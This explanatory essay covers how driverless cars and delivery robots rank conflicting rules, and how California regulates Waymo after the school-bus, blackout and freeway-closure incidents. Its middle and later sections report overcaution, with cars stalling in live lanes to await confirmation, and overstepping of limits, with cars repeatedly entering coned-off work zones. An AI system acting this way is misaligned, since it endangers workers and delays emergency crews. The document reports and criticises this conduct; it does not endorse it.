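Not being blocked has the highest rank, and a short path has the lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle are in between, and neither is ranked above the other. B, C and D all beat A, and C beats D because it is shorter. But B and C are incomparable, because B breaks the clearance rule more, C breaks the lane rule more, and no higher rule favours either. The car takes B if the designers rank lane-keeping above clearance, and C if they rank clearance higher.

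Rulebooks can also account for fault. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one facing the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because this gave it more distance to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. Censi and colleagues say that this ranking captures RSS. The experiment also shows that a rule against being at fault can lead to a faster impact.

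### The school bus as a rulebook

Suppose a car has stopped for a loading school bus and an ambulance is stuck behind it. The figures are made up.

| | "Stay stopped": seconds spent driving past the loading bus | "Do not impede": seconds in a priority vehicle's way |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits | 0 | 30 |
| Car drives on | 4 | 0 |

If "stay stopped" ranks above "do not impede", waiting is better even though it breaks the lower rule more, because driving on breaks the higher one more. With the opposite ranking, which Waymo's software effectively used, driving on is better. Without any ranking, the two options are incomparable, and something outside the rulebook has to decide. The correct ranking, with "stay stopped" higher, also works when the software wrongly detects that the car is in the way, as Waymo's apparently did.

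If the car concludes that the bus is not loading, as on East Oltorf Street, the 4 in the table becomes a 0. Driving on no longer seems to break either rule, and waiting seems to break the second one, so driving on is better under every possible ranking.

Designers could also write exceptions into the rules instead of ranking them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers have done this for care robots. In its example, a robot opens the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. It then refuses and says why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. A car could likewise make way for priority vehicles unless it was beside a loading school bus. Exceptions are easy to read, and people without technical training can help to write them, but a car might need many of them.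 Censi and colleagues estimate that it would take about 200 rules to cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, and any pair might need an exception. Exceptions, like rankings, also only work if the sensors are right. If the robot wrongly detects that an undressed user is dressed, it will open the curtains.

### Weights instead of ranks

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give norms weights. They write each norm in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", so that "always: no human is injured" is a norm. This is partly so that a robot can one day cite its norms when people query its behaviour. In many standard logics of obligation, two conflicting duties imply that everything is obligatory, which would make such answers worthless. Kasenberg and Scheutz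 avoid this by letting the robot suspend a norm for one time step at a cost equal to its weight. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected value of

Σ *γ*ᵗ × (the weights of the norms it suspends at step *t*),

summed over all future steps *t* from zero. The discount factor *γ*, which is 0.99 in their tests, makes each step count 1% less than the one before.

Their simulated robot cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them at random. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking over someone 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting people be injured 40,000. They tried it on three conflicts:

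- **A puddle** would damage the robot but dries up in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming costs 200, so the robot waits.
- **Broken glass** would damage the robot and injure the person, who has a one in eight chance of entering at each step. Ignoring it for a single step costs 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums the glass and takes the damage.
- **Broken glass, with the person on the phone,** leaves the robot a third option, which is to interrupt with a warning and never clean up. The interruption costs 3.96 on average, because the call may end first, and the dirty floor costs 100 over the whole future. The total of 103.96 is still less than 200, so the robot interrupts.

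These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on *γ*, which seems like a technical setting. If *γ* were 0.995, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor would be 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass.

A strict ranking of injury, damage, interruption and cleaning, in that order, would have produced the same choices in all three cases. Ranking and weighting lead to different choices when small violations add up or when a serious one is unlikely. Suppose that driving past a bus that is loading children has a weight of 100 and blocking an ambulance has a weight of 1 per second, without discounting. A car with these weights would wait if it expected to block the ambulance for 90 seconds, but drive past the bus if it expected to block it for 110. Under a strict ranking with the bus rule higher, the car would wait for as long as the bus was loading. But the same ranking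 would also stop the car from edging half a metre towards the bus to let the ambulance through, if the bus rule counted any movement as a violation.

Unlikely harms cause trouble for both methods. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, the robot would accept up to a 0.5% chance of injuring someone to save itself from damage, which few people would agree to. A strict ranking that puts injury first would rule this out. But a car that ranks "stay stopped" first and compares expected violations would never leave, because even when it is 99.9999% sure that the bus has finished loading, driving on carries a slightly higher expected violation than waiting. The designers would have to treat risks below some threshold as zero, and setting that threshold would mean trading safety against delay, just as setting weights does.

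*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks from known outcomes to risky ones, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies this extension to controlling a vehicle's movements. Both papers also show that a rulebook can combine ranks and weights. A fully ranked rulebook is a strict order, but rules of equal rank can be combined into a weighted sum. A car could therefore rank human safety above everything else and weigh comfort against punctuality at a lower rank. This seems better than using only ranks or only weights, provided that somebody has chosen the cut-off below which risks are negligible.

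Kasenberg and Scheutz's method also takes exponentially more computing as norms are added, because a robot with *n* norms has 2*ⁿ* possible combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step. That is 16 for the vacuum cleaner and about 10⁶⁰ for a car with 200 rules. Their robot always knows exactly what is in the rooms, though not where the person will go next, so the method would cope with a wrong answer about a school bus no better than a rulebook would.

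### Who sets the order

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in the distance formula, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other. So far, companies have done much of this work. In 2022 IEEE, an engineers' association, issued a standard on the assumptions about other road users that developers of driverless cars must consider. IEEE (2026) reports that a guide to applying the standard came out in April 2025 and that an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user. The eight voting members of the standard's working group are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Nvidia. Government agencies occasionally attend as observers. According to IEEE's *WG*, the group's web page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction.

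The companies know best what their vehicles can do, but they also have a stake in which assumptions the rules allow. If they may assume that other vehicles brake gently, their cars can follow more closely and finish trips sooner, but the people in the vehicles ahead bear part of the risk.

Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not choose the most important priorities. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. They consider nearly every ranking open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. SpaceWar reports that Slutsky, Frazzoli and Wongpiromsarn published new work on rulebooks in an IEEE robotics journal in February 2026.

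*ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driverless cars, arranges rules in groups whose order can change with the context. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above the rules of the road, allowing it to drive against the traffic. An algorithm reorders the groups until the rulebook matches people's judgments of sample trajectories as closely as possible. This method is quick and can reveal rankings that nobody has put into words, but it has the same weaknesses as opinion polls. Opinions can change within a few years, as those of Railton's students did, and the people polled may not include everyone affected. People who judge a video of a car at a school bus, for instance, are unlikely to include the driver of the ambulance behind it.

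Leaving rules unranked only postpones the decision. Censi and colleagues value the freedom this gives manufacturers, but a car still has to act, and nuTonomy's developers kept adding priorities until they had ranked every outcome. Manufacturers can safely differ on whether a car should squeeze past an obstacle or cross the line when nobody is coming the other way, but not on who goes first at a junction. So regulators need to rank at least the rules that other road users rely on to predict what a car will do.

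### When caution gets in the way

A car can also be too careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a driver who would block traffic in most societies by changing lanes only when no other car would have to adjust its speed. The distance formula has the same problem if its assumptions are too pessimistic. If it assumes that the car in front might stop instantly, the rear car in the example must stay 41.9 metres behind instead of 27.8. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,160 cars an hour instead of 1,670. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses RSS to space out aircraft in urban flight corridors, and cautions that RSS guarantees safety but not the flow of traffic.

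RSS does not penalize obstruction. A car that never sets off satisfies all the RSS rules, just as a social law against all movement would prevent every collision in Shoham and Tennenholtz's building. The third rule also leaves cars open to the trick that Californian drivers played on the early Waymos. Someone who pushes in while an RSS car still has room to brake is never to blame for a crash, because the RSS car always brakes and so there is no crash.

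Delay can be a violation in a rulebook, but it usually ranks near the bottom, where it matters only if the higher rules are tied. If more clearance were always better under the clearance rule, a car would take a long detour to gain a centimetre. Censi and colleagues prevent this by making the violation zero beyond a set clearance, so the car has no reason to detour for more room. They suggest learning that clearance from local driving, so that a car in a crowded city would pass closer than one on an empty road.

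## California's sanctions on driverless cars

In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped it and found a Waymo with an empty driver's seat. The police department said, "Since there was no human driver, a ticket couldn't be issued" (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*).

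The officers could see that the car had broken a rule. But in California a ticket for a moving violation went to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, as Jonathan Groveman explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. Groveman is a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses drivers and also issues permits to driverless car companies. (In Austin, the school district was sending Waymo citations that same autumn for passing its buses.)

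Officers could give driverless cars parking tickets, because they can leave a ticket on an empty car. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). Together the fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo pays the fines and says it is working on its parking, but it received 577 of the tickets at a single address near Pier 39, where it has apparently found it easier to pay than to stop parking.

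### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut off nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars do the same, but occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

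Waymo's post gives no figure for the delays, but the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. There was more than one such stop for every five dark signals the cars crossed, although some cars may have been stuck in the general gridlock. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

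Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. One car waiting half a minute for an answer delays a few drivers, but problems arise when hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same unusual situation and depend on the same staff for answers.

A simple model with made-up figures shows how suddenly this can go wrong. Suppose 500 cars are in the blackout area and each meets a dark signal after every ten minutes of driving. Ten remote agents each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send a request at a share *q* of the signals, the agents can keep up as long as *q* is below about 40%. Above that, the queue grows until only 200/*q* cars are still moving, few enough that requests arrive no faster than 20 a minute. The other 500 − 200/*q* cars are standing still.

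| Share of dark signals at which cars send a request | Cars standing still at any time | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 5 | Half a minute |
| 50% | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 250 | 12.5 minutes |
| 100% | 300 | 15 minutes |

From the first row to the second, the cars become two and a half times as likely to send a request, and the number of stopped cars rises twentyfold. Engineers who watched the system on a normal day or during a small outage would have seen only the conditions in the first row.

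Having 20 agents would cut the number of cars standing still to about 12 at 50%, but there would still be 100 at 100%. State senator Dave Cortese has introduced a bill to limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. He also wants operators to know California's traffic laws. The state requires them to hold a driving licence, but a foreign licence is enough, according to the Assembly's paper.

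The model leaves out cars that block each other. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system deals with each car separately. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that the phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the queue might have been overloaded. Waymo's account supports the last of these, but without the number of requests, agents or unanswered calls, outsiders can't tell whether the queue explains all the stops.

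Asking for confirmation was the safe choice at the school bus in Austin, but waiting in the road at a dark traffic signal also causes harm, and the car already has a rule that lets it proceed without advice. It would make sense for a car that has waited, say, 30 seconds to go through as at any four-way stop, or to pull over if it is too unsure. Smith says that a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve the industry's "level 4" label, which is for cars that can get themselves to safety without a person's help.

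Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power outages so that they would cross dark signals "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but agents will no longer check some of the decisions they used to check. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often agents corrected the cars, which Waymo hasn't published.

### The rules since July 2026

California began changing its rules before either event. The legislature passed AB 1777, the law behind the new rules, in 2024, after public safety officials in San Francisco complained about driverless cars. The DMV took until April 2026 to finish the regulations. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records that one round of public comment closed on 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout.

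Under the previous rules, which dated from 2018, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. This became a problem in August 2023, when cars belonging to Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, froze at intersections, obstructed emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV did not want to shut Cruise down completely, so it got the company to agree to halve its fleet.

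The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the new text. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to meet these time limits:

| What happens | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer issues a notice of noncompliance | Send it to the DMV | 72 hours |
| The officer marks the notice for priority review, because the car seemed dangerous | Send it to the DMV | 24 hours |
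| An emergency official calls the company's dedicated line or uses the car's voice link | Connect the official to staff who know the car's situation | 30 seconds |
| An emergency official declares an area off limits | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid it | 2 minutes |

The 30-second rule deals directly with the 53 minutes on hold. The two-minute rule only requires the company to send the instruction within two minutes, and a car caught in a jam may take much longer to get out. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), warns that a company may lose part or all of its permit if its cars violate a closed area.

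The San Bruno officers had no notice of noncompliance to issue. An officer who issues one writes down the alleged violation, the time, the place and the licence plate, confirms that the car was driving itself, and leaves the form with the registration papers in the car. The notice has no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper, though journalists call it a ticket. A person who gets a ticket pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. After a notice, the DMV reviews the incident and can demand data from the company. Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the department may restrict or suspend a permit if the company can't correct the problem or its cars keep repeating it. He said the department addresses the company because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour. This practical reason doesn't depend on whether a car can break a rule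 or only malfunction.

The weak point is how a notice reaches the DMV. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car has to send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, only the company has to, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation. In its memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the DMV warns that a company can lose a permit for submitting a notice late, but the department can't tell that a notice is late unless it already knows about it.

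Nobody appears to have published a count of the notices issued since July, so it is unclear how often officers use them or whether they have changed how the cars drive. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the notices would force companies to do better. Cortese doubted that the rules would change much in the short term.

The DMV's new intermediate powers may matter more. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, keep off certain roads, operate for fewer hours or put safety drivers back in its cars. It normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it can restrict or suspend one immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime. The DMV must lift the restriction once the company satisfies it that the problem has been dealt with.

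Emergency crews continued to complain after the rules took effect. On 8 July, the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire engines (Axios, *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026). In October, California added a penalty for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). With a fixed limit, officials don't have to argue about what the car was trying to do. But half an hour is a long time for somebody waiting for an ambulance, so officials will have to deal with most obstructions through the faster rules on phone calls and closed areas.

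### Closed lanes and a traffic break

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May in which cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger on a ride in May, who recalled construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said that the car "sped up".

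Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The report doesn't say which cars had which fault. The first is a fault in how the cars ranked priorities, like the one behind the school bus recall. Waymo changed how the cars rank priorities and how they recognise construction zones. It also made them slow down whenever they detect that they might be in one, which is a sensible precaution because it works even when the car is unsure. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 25 June, nine days after it began to install the update.

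On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow down or hold back everyone behind them, usually to keep the road ahead clear. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. A human driver would understand that movement immediately, and would probably have slowed down without it.

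Waymo then limited where its cars could use freeways so they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove through lanes that crews had coned off for roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It found an "imminent hazard" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were at work, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. The department said the latest incidents happened after Waymo had made fixes in response to the ones in May, and despite an earlier restriction.

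Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to reconcile with its recall of about 4,500 cars later that month, which cited 11 entries into closed freeway lanes since 1 October, or roughly two a week.

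The cars still run on city streets, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that Waymo may test on freeways outside California with a human safety driver. To return to California's freeways, the company has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It had not done so by 25 November, when Infobae reported the recall.

### Whether a low crash rate is an answer

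Waymo says that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. Raw crash counts can look much worse. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo's share is so large mostly because it runs by far the largest service. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but Waymo had also put many more cars on the road. More than 80% of the 186 crashes reported in the county by early October 2026 caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. The newspaper's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles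 is falling.

These figures give Waymo a serious argument against the ban. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes on a certain set of freeway trips and Waymo's cars would have 18. If the ban sent all those passengers back to human drivers, injury crashes on those trips would rise more than fivefold. The ban would then protect some road workers but endanger a larger number of passengers and other motorists.

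But the 82% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles. The company launched its freeway service only in 2025 and has paused it twice, so most of those miles must have been on city streets. Even if the average is correct, it may be a poor guide to how the cars behave near roadworks at freeway speed.

The lack of injuries is not very reassuring either. The entries on 5 and 9 November involved six cars and no collisions. Even if each entry had a 40% chance of ending in a collision, six in a row would pass without one about one time in 20. If the risk were 10% per entry, which no road crew would accept, six in a row would pass without a collision more than half the time.

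A better crash rate on freeways would address only part of the complaint. Workers put out cones so that they can work in a lane without watching every approaching car, which is only possible if drivers stay out. A car that drives between the cones takes away that assurance even if it hits no one. The workers also get little of the benefit. Lower crash rates help everyone on the road, but the added risk falls on the people behind the cones, so they can object for the same reason as the driver on the side street who always has to wait. Crash figures also leave out obstruction. If none of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout led to a collision, they would not affect Waymo's crash record, however many people they delayed.

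People don't accept this defence from each other either. A driver who has gone 20 years without a crash still gets a ticket for driving through a closed lane. Restricting Waymo's whole fleet is more like suspending one bad driver than punishing thousands of good ones, because the cars share their software. Seven of them drove between the cones on a single day in May. Waymo could reply that the state doesn't ban everyone else from the freeway when it tickets one driver, but human drivers make their mistakes separately.

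The crash rate should affect how severe a sanction is. Waymo's is a good reason not to take its cars off the road altogether, and the DMV left them on the city streets, where most of the favourable evidence comes from. Under the 2018 rules, the department would have had to choose between suspending the permit and negotiating, as it did with Cruise.

### What it takes to answer a query

A sanction can punish a company for a breach, but the DMV needs an explanation to judge whether the breach will happen again. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes what giving such an explanation involves, with the aim of software agents that can eventually give explanations themselves. It starts from research on how people and organisations hold each other to account. From the work of Schillemans, it takes a three-phase process in which one party provides information about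 what it did, the two sides debate it, and the other party reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. Cranefield and Oren add that an agent that expects to be questioned has to decide beforehand what information to preserve. They also cite Gibbons's four kinds of remedy, which are correcting the failure, penalising those responsible, compensating the victims and guaranteeing that it won't happen again.

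| Stage | What it requires | Who supplies it in California |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Evidence of what the car perceived and why it acted | The car and its maker, with some evidence from police and bystanders |
| Account | An explanation that others can question | The company |
| Judgement | A decision on whether the explanation is good enough | The DMV |
| Remedy | Correction, penalty, compensation or prevention | The company changes its software, the DMV restricts permits, and the company or its insurer pays for damage |

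The car supplies only raw records, and California's rules on these are strongest for collisions. A company must store at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a crash and keep it for three years. There is no similar requirement when a car enters a closed lane without a collision. After a notice of noncompliance, the DMV can demand data, but the video mentioned in the rule begins with the traffic stop, after the violation has ended. The DMV may ask for more if the company still has it.

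The new reports on immobilised vehicles have a similar gap. Companies must now report every quarter on cars that got stuck in a traffic lane, how long they stood there and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if a person had to drive or retrieve the car. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips in the blackout. Many of the 1,593 stops might therefore not have appeared in these reports.

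How good an account is depends on who asks for it. Cranefield and Oren describe two old traditions. In one, an auditor checks a steward's books against fixed standards. In the other, a politician tries to persuade an assembly that what he did was justified. Waymo's post about the blackout belongs to the second tradition. In it, the company reported that its cars had crossed 7,000 signals, but not how many times they had got stuck. Smith thinks the company should explain what happened and why, admit what it doesn't yet know, and report when it has made the changes it promises. The DMV can insist on something closer to an audit. It can require a company to identify every incident of the same type and provide the contributing factors, the video, the software version and the steps it has taken since, and it can suspend the company's permit if it fails to respond.

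A dishonest account of a failure can have worse consequences than the failure itself. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors, its owner, later stopped funding the company.

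Someone with authority also has to decide between competing descriptions. Waymo called the freeway entries largely isolated, and the DMV called them recurring. The DMV's public finding settled which description would count, much as the notice about barging would settle it for Hadfield and Weingast's two wards.

Compensation is the narrowest of the four remedies. Companies must prove that they can pay for deaths, injuries and property damage in collisions, but this doesn't help people whom the cars only delayed. The guarantee against repetition has so far failed on the freeways, where Waymo was carrying passengers again in June before it had finished updating its cars. Waymo must now convince the DMV before it can return to carrying passengers there.

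Accountability can also make cars too careful. Cranefield and Oren cite research by March and Olsen, who found that people who expect to answer for their actions become more wary of change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute this to human psychology and don't expect it in an agent that reasons well about accountability. But a rational company might respond in the same way. If it can lose access to the freeways when a car drives into a closure, but loses almost nothing when a car stops to ask for advice, it will make its cars ask more often, which is how they came to block San Francisco during the blackout. The October penalty discourages stopping in the wrong place, but it applies only after 30 minutes and only if the car is in the way of an emergency crew.

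## Delivery robots on sidewalks

Few written rules cover who goes first on a sidewalk, and people manage with glances, small changes of course and the occasional sharp word. Someone who has to step off the sidewalk for a delivery robot therefore usually can't point to a rule it has broken, as a road crew can when a Waymo drives between the cones on a freeway. Companies such as Starship, Coco and Serve now use sidewalk robots to deliver takeaway meals and groceries. Starship's model is about knee-high, has six wheels and weighs around 35 kg.

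### Three encounters

On the morning of 31 August 2026, Becca Ostien came upon at least a dozen Coco robots on North Clark Street in Chicago. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* reports that the ones in the middle seemed to be trying to get out, while those at the ends stood still. "Without agile feet, no one could have gotten by," Ostien said. Coco blamed a "deployment error", in which several robots changed route simultaneously as they left their station for the day. The company apologized, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco also said it had added safeguards but did not describe them.

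The robots broke a norm that also applies to people, which is that a group stopping on the sidewalk has to leave room for others to pass. If Coco's account is right, the fault was in fleet coordination. Each robot may have detected its neighbours perfectly, and better cameras would not have cleared the jam. A short delay between departures might have prevented it. At the robots' top speed of about 5 mph, setting off 30 seconds apart would put about 67 metres between them, and a dozen could leave within six minutes. Limiting the number of robots per block would also help when a jam starts for another reason, such as a breakdown.

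Ostien judged the robots by what they did, as drivers at an intersection judge a car, and was not much interested in the cause. "Maybe they're not designed to work that way, but they are working that way," she told CBS News.

The second encounter was in Miami. Camron Bridgford, who had worked on a 2021 trial of delivery robots in four cities, was eating outside a restaurant when she saw two robots block each other until one backed out, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* Neither robot seems to have broken a norm. Each presumably stopped because it detected the other, so perception probably worked, but they had no right-of-way rule or other convention for deciding which should reverse.

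A robot that stops and waits can get by among people because they walk around it. When two such robots meet, each waits for the other to go around. *Am I the only one who hates delivery robots?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a similar stand-off between two Coco robots outside a café. It lasted several minutes and forced several people into the street, and the columnist's husband, who uses a cane, had to pick his way around the robots. The columnist clearly dislikes the robots, but the details are specific.

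When two robots block each other, leaving it to chance which one backs out can be slow. Suppose that every 15 seconds each robot backs out with probability *p*, and that the jam clears only if exactly one of them does. The chance of that is 2*p*(1 − *p*) per attempt, so clearing the jam takes more than two and a half minutes on average if *p* is 5%, but only 30 seconds if *p* is 50%. A fixed rule is better still, such as having the robot heading towards the lower house numbers reverse. If companies agreed on such a rule, it would work between their robots without the negotiation between fleets that Open-RMF uses indoors.

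The third encounter was between a delivery robot and an elderly person. Ardy Kassakhian, now the mayor of Glendale, California, told the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline that he had seen the two in a "stand-off". He added that Glendale's sidewalks aren't particularly wide, but didn't say who gave way.

Most people would expect the robot to give way here, but at least three different faults could explain why it did not:

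- It may have detected an obstacle without recognising a person who was waiting to pass.
- It may have recognised the person but ranked its own route higher.
- It may have stopped in order to yield while the person also waited, so that both yielded and neither moved.

The third seems quite likely, because these robots are good at stopping. Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* quotes Ara Najarian, who was mayor before Kassakhian, defending them because "they're able to stop for pedestrians". But to give way on a narrow sidewalk, a robot in the middle has to reverse or pull over to the side. If this was the fault, better sensors or a higher rank for pedestrians would not have fixed it, because the robot already had the right priority but acted on it in the wrong way. Only the operator's records could show which of the three it was.

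### What the written rules cover

Several countries make delivery robots follow pedestrian rules or make drivers treat a robot at an intersection as though it were a pedestrian, according to *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a report from the International Organization for Standardization. These rules settle who goes first when a robot and a car meet at a crosswalk, but they help much less on the sidewalk, where pedestrians rarely have a formal right of way over each other and rely on habits that robots don't share. To protect people there, the law must also require robots to yield to them.

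ISO also cautions that although a robot can have the right of way under these laws in some circumstances, as a bicycle and its rider can, it has no "social rights". A driver who must stop for a robot at a crosswalk therefore owes it no further courtesy, since the rule serves to make the robot's crossing predictable.

The report is Part 1 of ISO 4448, a planned series on robots in public areas. ISO published it in August 2024 as a 24-page technical report. It gives an overview and leaves the detailed rules of conduct to later parts, most of which are at an early stage. According to ISO's schedule, the comment period on a working draft of Part 2, which covers operational concepts, closed on 17 November 2025. ISO registered Part 3, about how a robot anticipates risks in the middle distance, on 4 May 2026, and an ISO working group has since prepared a draft.

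The parts that matter most for the three encounters are further behind. Part 5 will cover which paths robots may use, and Part 7 how they must behave there. ISO received both proposals on 2 May 2024 and had published neither part by the end of 2026.

Part 1 introduces one useful quantity, the "shy distance", which is the minimum distance, set by a local authority, that a robot must try to keep from bystanders. Other distances can be multiples of it. In ISO's example, two robots may pass each other at half the shy distance, while a robot that follows a person may have to stay three shy distances behind. The longer following distance is sensible because someone walking ahead of a robot can't see it coming. But a minimum distance doesn't determine who reverses when there is too little room, so it would not have helped the robots in Miami.

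### Who steps aside

Field studies give some idea of how people cope without such rules. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports one from a former navy base in Amsterdam that is now open to the public. In the summer of 2022, two observers took turns steering a 50 kg robot, about a metre long, by remote control. The one with the controller stayed within about ten metres of the robot and tried not to look involved. The robot kept to one side at a slow walking pace and did not react to people, except to make an emergency stop when someone was within half a metre in front of it.

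The other observer filled in a form for every conflict, defined as a situation in which the robot and a person would collide unless one of them changed speed or direction. In well over 30 hours they recorded 427 conflicts, 69% of them head-on. The robot made an emergency stop in 13 conflicts, and in the other 97% people got out of its way, usually well before they had to.

Because the robot never gave way, this figure shows how much people do to avoid a robot that does nothing to avoid them. It doesn't show how much of the avoiding they do around a commercial robot that also steers around them. Five of the 13 emergency stops came from the 14 conflicts with people who were standing still, while the other 413 conflicts produced eight. Someone who is already walking can pass a robot by changing direction slightly, but someone who is standing has to start moving to let it by. The people standing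 still may also have been less likely to notice the robot, since people who stand in groups tend to face each other.

Age also affected how people yielded, which is relevant to Glendale. Older people yielded later than younger ones on narrow sidewalks, about 1.5 metres wide, but earlier on wide ones. Zhou suggests that some older people had reduced mobility and expected the robot to make allowance for it. The seven people with strollers also left less space and looked at the robot for longer, and the observers thought they were waiting for it to yield. The numbers are small and the observers guessed people's ages, but the results fit the idea that people weigh how much effort yielding will take for each side. The robot's operators were affected too, and gave way unintentionally, against their instructions, all three times someone came along carrying large boxes.

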